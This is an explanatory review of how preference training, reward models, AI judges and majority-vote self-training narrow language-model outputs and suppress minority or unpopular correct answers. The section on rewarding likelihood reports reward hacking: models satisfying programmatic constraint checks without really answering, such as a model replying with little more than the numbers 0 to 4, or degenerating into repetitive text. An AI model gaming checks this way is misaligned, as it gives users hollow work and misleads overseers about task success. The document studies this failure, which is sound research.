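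Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models may also prefer familiar text. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), AI judges favoured answers from models in their own family. The judges also found those answers easier to predict, with an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for answers from other families. Adjusting for likelihood reduced the family preference by 61%, but the study leaves open whether likelihood causes the preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

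### Equal correctness is not equal merit

Two answers can be equally correct but differ greatly in clarity. Wang and colleagues asked for separate ratings of coherence, defined as "consistency and clarity of expression", and these had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. They later measured coherence automatically by the text's perplexity under a base model, taking low perplexity to mean high coherence. Zhang and colleagues use almost exactly the same quantity to measure familiarity.

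A muddled sentence is harder to predict and less helpful, so some of α could reflect raters' preference for clear writing, which a developer would want to keep. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only for correctness, but researchers could check this by adding the coherence ratings, which cover the same answers, to the regression.

Relevance could have a similar effect. The base model scores each answer given the prompt, and many HelpSteer prompts ask for a summary, a rewrite or facts from a supplied text. An answer that sticks to the text is easier to predict than one that departs from it, and is usually more helpful. Length may also contribute, because longer texts tend to be easier to predict per token, and raters gave slightly higher helpfulness scores to wordier answers (a correlation of 0.26).

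The test could also miss some bias because it relies on correctness ratings from the same raters who judged helpfulness. If a rater wrongly marks a true but surprising claim as an error, the analysis attributes the low helpfulness rating to a difference in merit.

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that raters favour more probable answers when correctness ratings are equal. But the problems make it much less certain that raters favour familiarity for its own sake.

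### How training amplifies a small preference

If training starts from the base model, the biased reward can go straight into the earlier formula for preference training with a KL penalty. The noise term cancels out, which leaves:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\left(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\right)/\beta}$$

Since *e* raised to the power (α/β) log π equals π raised to the power α/β, the two factors that contain the base probability combine:

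$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without typicality bias (α = 0), γ is 1, and equally good answers keep their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) strengthens the effect.

Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α equals β, so γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which total 0.38. Dividing each square by 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ were 5, they would be about 92%, 7% and 1%.

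A rare answer can still win if it is good enough, because the formula includes true merit, but the bias increases how much better it must be. For the 20% answer to become as likely as the 50% one, its merit must be higher by γβ times the logarithm of 2.5, so a γ of 2 doubles the required difference compared with a γ of 1.

### Why the measured α does not give the size of the effect

It is tempting to put the measured α into this formula. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ comes to 6.7, and the three answers end up at about 97%, 3% and less than 1%. But this mixes up two units. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-likelihoods averaged per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For answers that are all *N* tokens long, the exponent should be

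$$\gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta N}$$

HelpSteer's answers average 497 characters, or about 100 tokens. At that length, γ is only 1.06, and the three answers end up at 51%, 30% and 19%.

The bias can still matter, because two long answers usually differ in likelihood far more than these three do. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.6 nats per token, they differ by 60 nats in total, and an exponent of 1.06 multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier one by about 30. The size of the effect also depends on how a developer scales the rewards. The HelpSteer estimates support the direction of the predicted change, but they can't show that typicality bias is strong enough to produce the observed collapse.

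Zhang and colleagues also measured how the variety of poems changed over the post-training of Tulu 3, an open model with a saved copy from each stage. Their diversity score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after fine-tuning on example answers, and 10.8 after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the first used no preference data. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. Preference training can also shrink minority answers when α is zero.

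### What α predicts for dialects and surprising claims

The α from the HelpSteer test gives a rough prediction for dialects and for unusual claims, though the test covered neither. The AAL tweets that Yang studied had a log-likelihood about 1.06 nats per token below their WME versions. With an α of 0.57, that difference would produce a reward gap of 0.6, and raters would choose the AAL version 35% of the time.

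That prediction fits badly with the results of Mire and colleagues, in which nine of 17 reward models preferred the AAL versions of mostly the same tweets. Either the reward models did not learn this bias from their raters, or a single α does not apply to every kind of text. HelpSteer covers a narrow range of text because all its answers came from one model.

The predicted penalty for a surprising claim is tiny. If one word in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.25, the average log-likelihood falls by 0.055 nats, and the chance that raters choose the answer over an equally good one falls from 50% to 49%. Raters may well reject such an answer because they wrongly think the claim is false, but that would be a factual error rather than a preference for familiar wording.

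### Rewarding likelihood directly

If more typical answers were simply better, rewarding a model for likelihood could improve it. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding likelihood in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model had to answer requests while meeting constraints that a program can check. Models can pass these checks without answering properly. For example, when a request required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than the numbers 0 to 4.

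The researchers compared several rewards. The simplest was the share of constraints that an answer met. A second added a bonus for likelihood, equal to 0.1 times the exponential of the answer's average log-likelihood. They calculated the likelihood with the model as it was before this training and left the constraints out of the prompt. Answers that failed every constraint got no bonus. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

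| Reward | Constraint score (0–100) | Answer quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints plus bounded bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the likelihood bonus, quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The answers became long and repetitive, which made them easy to predict. Training reduced the share of distinct two-token sequences in an answer from 71% to 18%.

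The bonus was very small. At the average likelihoods in the table, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.05, while an answer that met every constraint earned 1. But the researchers set β to only 0.001, so the KL penalty did little to restrain the model.

Quality fell almost as far, to 2.16, when the model was rewarded only for meeting the constraints, so the bonus did not cause the whole decline. Without the bonus, the model failed in a different way, writing short, improbable answers that met the constraints but ignored the request.

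The bounded bonus avoided both problems. Before training, Yoon and colleagues had the model answer each request once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers set a lower and an upper limit. Answers between the limits received a fixed bonus, answers below the lower limit kept only their reward for meeting constraints, and answers above the upper limit received nothing. Quality held steady at 4.01, and the model still met more constraints than before training. Quality fell to 3.51 without the upper limit and to 2.16 without the lower one.

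In this experiment, likelihood helped detect answers that ignored the request, but maximising it was harmful. The results also suggest that the linear term α log π in the typicality formula cannot hold over the full range of likelihoods, because human raters would be unlikely to keep preferring more predictable text once it had turned into repetition.

The test of the direct bonus used one small model and an AI judge. The evidence for the bounded bonus is broader, covering five setups and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Average quality across these setups fell from 4.51 to 2.96 when the reward covered only the constraints, but was 4.59 with the bounded bonus.

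### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The method assumes that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt. Such a model would repeat the same joke whenever it was asked for one, but would give five different jokes when asked for five, because the most likely set has no repeats.

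The probabilities are meant to show that some answers are more common than others, which a plain list doesn't do. If the model states them accurately, a program can sample from the list in the same proportions as the base model would. In one test, a model asked directly to name a US state said California 95% of the time. When it gave several states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open training corpus. This method recovers what the model learned in pretraining, so it can't bring back a dialect or an opinion that a filter had already removed from the data.

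Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes. For each of 100 prompts per task, they collected 30 answers, one at a time or in groups of five. An automatic score measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In a separate study, people rated how similar pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
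|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic (0–100) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic (0–100) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic (0–100) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Lists with probabilities were the most varied on every measure. An AI judge scored them slightly lower for quality than single answers, by 0.9 points out of 100 for poems, 1.2 for jokes and 2.8 for stories. Diversity rose 1.5 to 2 times as much in bigger models as in smaller ones. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity when asked for lists with probabilities, and about a quarter when asked for single poems.

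Much of the gain comes simply from asking for a list. On the automatic score, the plain list accounts for 59% of the improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In the human ratings, it accounts for a similar share for jokes, but only about a third for poems and almost none for stories.

The gains are also weak evidence about what caused the collapse. If a model can still produce many good answers but gives only one, asking for several should help whether the collapse came from raters' taste, the fine-tuning examples or the training method. A direct test would be to train one assistant on ordinary preference data and another on the same data with the typicality bias removed.

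Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for every answer the model can give. Their measure is the sum of the quality scores of all distinct answers, divided by the highest possible score. They asked for a list either with a plain request at the end of the user's question or with the wording and layout of the original verbalized sampling prompt, and tested each version with and without probabilities. The table gives scores for 50 answers per question. The simple questions have a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week.

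| Model and questions | Plain request | Plain request with probabilities | Original layout without probabilities | Original layout with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, simple | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, simple | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The plain request for a full list beat the original layout with probabilities in all four rows. With the layout unchanged, adding probabilities helped Llama on the simple questions, hurt GPT-4o on the plain request, and otherwise made a difference of less than one point. For these two models, the layout of the prompt mattered more than the probabilities.

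Liu and colleagues did not test the method quite as Zhang and colleagues used it. They changed the prompt to ask for all possible answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for five at a time because they had noticed that quality drops when a model lists too many. GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama are also weaker than many of the models in the original experiments, and weaker models gained less from the method in those experiments too.

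Asking for a long list of answers can increase variety but lower quality. Liu and colleagues chose a model at random for each open-ended question and got 13.7 distinct answers out of 50 when they asked for one at a time, and 27.8 when they asked for a full list. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a 10-point scale, and answers near the end of a list tended to be the worst. However, the quality scores came from a reward model. If that model favors familiar text as the raters do, it may have given some of the later answers lower scores just because they were unusual.

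## How preference training treats minority opinions

Preference training can make a minority opinion rarer in a model's output even if raters don't favor familiar text and the reward model represents their preferences perfectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting distribution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the loss to this penalty in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model virtually disregards the minority's preferences.

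### What happens to a 70 to 30 split

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Under the standard preference formula, that split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3. Putting this gap into the formula for training with a KL penalty gives the odds between the two answers:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

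Here *p* is the share of raters who prefer each answer, and the starting model is a base model or a fine-tuned version of one. The table shows the formula's results for different starting models and values of β, with A listed first in each split.

| Starting model | β | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 70 to 30 |
| 70 to 30 | 1 | 84.5 to 15.5 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 | 2.3 to 97.7 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.1 | 99.98 to 0.02 |
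| 1 to 99 | 0.1 | 98 to 2 |

The trained model matches the raters only in the first row. In the second, A's lead counts twice, once from the raters and once from the starting model, which already shared the majority's view. In the third, the starting model leans so strongly toward the minority's opinion that the trained model still favors it over the opinion most raters hold.

With β at 0.1, the formula raises the odds among raters to the tenth power, so a model that started out giving both answers equally often ends up giving the minority answer about once in 4,800 tries. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to eliminate the other answer.

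Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that with a β of 0.1, a minority of 20% would get its preferred answer about once in a million tries.

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but point out that the model is still moving towards a distorted target. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance from the starting model does not remove the problem.

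Xiao and colleagues looked for lopsided starting models by having two small models each write two answers to the same prompt. The models usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models favored one answer much less strongly. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because two answers can express the same opinion in different words, and a longer text is usually less probable because it has more tokens. The researchers suspect that length is part of the explanation.

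The example also assumes that each answer takes one side. If most raters prefer an answer that sets out both views, the same amplification makes the model give that answer almost every time. Such a model would fail the distributional standard of pluralism but could meet the Overton standard, which requires only that it present the reasonable views.

### Preference matching

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. Training maximises the average of *r*(*y*) − log π(*y*), where *r* is an answer's reward and π is its probability under the model being trained. The best solution is

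$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

The starting model no longer appears in the formula. If A and B are the only possible answers, a reward gap of 0.85 gives a 70 to 30 split whatever the starting model preferred.

Real models can write a vast number of answers, most of them gibberish. The reward model was trained on little gibberish and may give it a passable score. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with the plain method, it wrote unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

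They therefore applied preference matching only to text to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This made the text readable again, but it also means the method helps least with answers that were already rare.

The table compares ordinary training with this restricted version at β = 1, using the best threshold for each model. Mismatch measures how far the model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers are from the reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. Entropy measures how varied the output is.

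| Model and training | Mismatch | Entropy | Perplexity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 2.23 | 1.05 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, preference matching | 1.57 | 0.79 | 5.64 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary | 1.17 | 1.84 | 6.64 | 89 |
| OPT-1.3B, preference matching | 0.89 | 1.57 | 6.78 | 241 |

The mismatch fell by 29% for Llama. For OPT it fell by at most 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68, with β at 0.1. In that OPT run, however, the researchers multiplied the rewards by ten, so the target exaggerated the raters' preferences.

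Entropy fell in both models, although the method was meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on answers that were already likely. They trained and tested the models on general conversations, so the results don't show whether either one became better at representing minority opinions.

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model in the formula but control its influence separately. The KL penalty combines two things: a reward for variety and a charge for writing text that the starting model finds unlikely. They give the first its own weight, written here as λ, and leave β as the weight of the second:

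$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,p(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

Ordinary training sets λ equal to β. Suppose a starting model favours the majority view 70 to 30. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, training moves it to about 72 to 28, close to the raters' own split. Ordinary training with the same β would give the minority answer a probability of about 1 in 11,000.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, raising λ made answers more varied, but quality eventually declined. The best results came from values of λ between ordinary training and full proportional representation. The method lost less quality than making the model's choice of each token more random, the usual way to get varied answers.

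### Values inherited from the base model

These calculations assume that the reward model represents its raters perfectly. Real reward models start out as language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that they keep some of the values they started with (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*).

The researchers tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score the words in its vocabulary as answers. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists had sorted by the values those words express.

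Llama reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma reward models did, and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The order reversed for a question about the worst thing ever, which suggests that the scores reflect approval and not just word frequency. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In both families, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten best answers, on average by 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

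In a second comparison, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma reward models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. This result is less clear because the ranks for authority, loyalty and sanctity differed in the same direction whether the question was about the best or the worst thing. One family of models may simply rate those words as likelier answers to either question.

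The pretrained language models already showed the difference in agency and communion in the probabilities they gave these words. To see whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with a second dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

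Reward models built on Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs still did not close their gap with either the Gemma or the Llama models. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

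A base model can therefore influence preference training twice, through the KL penalty and through the reward model. Preference matching removes or limits only the first influence, because it reproduces whatever preferences the reward model has. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in longer answers.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

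*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with public opinion. One of its datasets contains 493 US survey questions, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them tended to give a similar order (an average correlation of 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with stronger political ideologies less well.

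Part of this ranking may reflect how divided each group is. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, which converts to 50% each. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, its match would be 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.60 with a group that splits 90 to 10. A reward model that scores all answers equally would therefore seem to favour moderate or divided groups over those with strong shared views.

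Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent. The effects were small, and most of the reward models matched the groups better without the instruction. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Finished chat models show a clearer political lean in tests. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight chat models role-played political scenarios. They averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones, with little difference between models on most traits. This doesn't show that reward models caused the lean, because the training text also leans liberal.

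In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Four pretraining corpora had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the post-training data for Olmo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 for fine-tuning examples and 4.5 to 1 for preference data. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents.

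Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training text had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the models trained on it. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't show that changing the text would change the model. The number of left-leaning documents in preference data also doesn't show which answers the raters preferred. How post-training narrowed Olmo 3's answers on contested topics is covered in a later section.

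### Whether filters remove dissent

There is little direct evidence on whether pretraining filters remove dissenting opinions. The best test would be to write arguments for majority and minority positions in the same style and run a filter over both. None of the studies discussed here did this for political, religious or scientific dissent.

Quality filters do not seem to screen out politics as a subject. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both increased the share of pages about politics, health, science and history. But a filter could keep more political pages while dropping the least conventional ones. Comment sections probably contain many unpopular opinions, and the DCLM classifier kept more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu did.

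Ceron and colleagues found very similar positions on the eight issues across pretraining corpora with different filters, and they conclude that filtering has only a limited effect on overall political content. But all of these corpora had already been through some selection, so the comparison can't show what the first filters removed. A left-to-right ratio would also miss the loss of small movements on either side.

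Website owners affect the political mix of training data before any quality filter runs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked which of 3,668 news outlets block OpenAI's training crawler. 58% of politically neutral outlets did, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning ones. Outlets with a reputation for accuracy were also far more likely to block it.

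Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb text from hyperpartisan sites rose by a relative 29% for the right and 19% for the left. The share from highly factual outlets fell by 41%. The researchers did not isolate the effect of blocking, but there is no sign in these figures that strongly partisan views are disappearing from the corpus. The shifts also show why page counts are a poor guide to how many people hold an opinion.

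### Disagreement about values and about facts

Matching the share of raters who prefer each answer makes sense only for some questions. Xiao and colleagues require it only for questions that have no single correct answer and depend on opinions or preferences. If 30% of people would rather their city spent money on parks than on roads, they aren't mistaken, and a model that never mentions their view misrepresents the public. But a model that matched raters on whether vaccines cause autism would give a false answer three times in ten if 30% of them believed it.

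On factual questions, amplifying the majority view can improve accuracy. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of 11 raters is right about 92% of the time. Slocum and colleagues similarly argue for giving the majority some extra weight when disagreement is due to random error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the study's preference data, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. Full proportional representation would preserve those mistakes along with real differences of opinion.

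Many disputes involve both facts and values. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy. How each policy affects inequality is a factual question, while how much unemployment or lost revenue would be acceptable in return is a question of values. A model that simply matched the survey results would treat factual errors as if they were differences in values.

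Ceron and colleagues do not call for equal balance between all opinions, because that could mean including defenses of Nazism. A model that gives each opinion as often as the public holds it may also serve an individual user badly, since someone who asks once gets one opinion drawn at random. An answer that describes the main positions and roughly how many people hold them would be more useful. If the public is divided along group lines, developers can train for several groups at once instead of averaging their preferences.

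A model can describe a minority claim accurately, with the evidence for and against it, without endorsing it. To do that, it must have learned about the claim, which is a reason to keep dissenting text in the pretraining data even when the claim is probably false.

Some minority claims about facts are true, so amplifying the majority's preference is harmful when most raters share a misconception. If 70% of them prefer the false answer, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained with a β of 0.1 would give the correct one about once in 4,800 tries. Preference matching would raise that only to 30% of tries, so a developer needs some way to check the answer besides asking the raters.

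## Correct answers that look unlikely

If most raters share a misconception, preference training makes the correct answer rarer. The same thing can happen without raters when developers train reasoning models. Developers have far more questions than verified solutions, so some have the model answer each question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. This works if mistakes vary and correct reasoning keeps leading to the same answer.

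### Rewarding the most frequent answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. If the developer collects 16 answers, the right one outnumbers the common wrong one about 18% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 64 answers, that falls to about 3%, because a larger sample more reliably identifies the model's most common answer, which is wrong in this case.

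Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this kind of vote into a reward. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the solutions. It answers each question 64 times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect when training includes a KL penalty. If the most frequent answer has probability *p*, a full round of training changes it to

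$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

The table applies this formula to the example, with β = 1. The last column shows the result if the reward came from a program that recognised the right answer.

| Rounds of training | Popular wrong answer, with voting | Right answer, with voting | Right answer, with a correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 54% |
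| 2 | 88% | 7% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 90% |

Each step of real training moves only part of the way towards these values. But He and colleagues prove that the popular answer's probability still approaches 100% if that answer keeps winning the vote and each step makes it more likely.

### Why voting often helps anyway

Despite this risk, the method produced large gains. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it had done more than learn to repeat those votes.

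At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's mistakes were scattered, with the most frequent answer making up just 16.6% of all answers. Even when the label was wrong, a wrong answer that differed from it correctly received no reward.

This explanation fails when the model often makes the same mistake. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10%, the most common mistake has 15%, and the other 75% of answers are all different. The vote gives a wrong label, but 75% of the rewards are correct. In the earlier example, where one mistake has a probability of 50%, only 20% are correct. In both cases the right answer gets no reward.

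### When voting makes a model worse

Gains from voting can disappear with longer training. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems, rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding correct answers at first, but then accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

In shorter runs of 600 steps, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also reports a sharp threshold in the number of problems, but found that models that started out confident never collapsed.

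Avoiding collapse does not protect unpopular correct answers. He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After about 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong for all of them, but the model's scores on two other mathematics tests had improved. A rising average score can therefore hide the loss of correct answers that the model used to give occasionally.

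They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with its own confidence, instead of a vote, as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single answer is right and *m* the number of votes. The probability that the vote misses the model's more likely answer is at most

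$$e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as *m* grows, but if ρ is below one half, the vote becomes more and more certain to be wrong. We cannot tell from the votes which case applies.

Wang and colleagues tested plain voting on 30 combinations of models and benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 23 and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. The largest measured fall was in a small general-purpose model, whose accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro dropped from 39.5% to 10.9%. A model of the same size specialised in mathematics rose from 55.2% to 65.9% on the same questions.

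One remedy is to withhold the reward when agreement is weak. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, reward the top answer only if it gets at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next most common answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 41.6% with their full method. With plain voting, it peaked at 14.5% and then declined. A smaller model did slightly worse with the full method than with voting.

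These thresholds would not help in the example, because a wrong answer with 50% of the votes and a 20-point lead passes both. The method also penalises answers that get less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was more uncertain than average when writing them. Yan and colleagues added the uncertainty condition to spare rare correct answers, but it would not spare those the model wrote with above-average uncertainty.

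A better remedy is to use evidence from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each solution's calculations into a short program and runs it. Solutions that pass the check get extra votes. In the example, the right answer would win if only correct solutions passed and each counted double, because its 30%, doubled to 60%, would exceed the wrong answer's 50%.

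Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder problems. Their method, which checks answers with a program, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8%. The check is only partly independent, because a language model writes the program and may misread the problem in the same way. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a model with verifiable rewards to read several solutions and combine their correct steps.

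### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no final answer to count, so developers use a language model to judge the responses. The model might score a correct answer lower because the text is unfamiliar to it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) gave early evidence for this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had eight models compare pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

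Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity under GPT-4, so they measured it under six open models. Four of these favoured low-perplexity answers, the ones they found more predictable, more strongly than people did. So did the Llama models tested later. The comparison with people matters because predictable answers may also be better, and human ratings partly account for that. For most of the models, having written the answer themselves made little difference. The researchers concluded that models favour their own answers because they find them familiar.

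Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, the judges' self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was still 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for health questions.

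In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on questions with known answers. They translated one of the two options into another language, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English option whether or not it was right. For one judge, this preference had a correlation with perplexity of only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

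Models can also choose a famous wrong answer over a less famous right one. In an example from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, whose Wikipedia page gets fewer views. Changing only the fame of the wrong options greatly changed accuracy. Correcting for popularity improved all 22 models tested, by up to 54.1 percentage points.

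None of these four studies asked judges to assess original research or true claims that contradict common belief. The multiple-choice results come closest, and they suggest that a judge's factual errors are a bigger danger to correct answers than unlikely wording is. A single surprising word barely changes the perplexity of a long answer, but a judge that has learned the popular error may reject the whole answer as false.

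### Rewards that ignore probability

Verifiable rewards avoid this danger, since they depend only on whether an answer is correct. A computer can check a proposed solution to an integral by comparing numerical values at a few points. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. He et al. point out that such checks don't become less reliable as a model's answers become more sophisticated.

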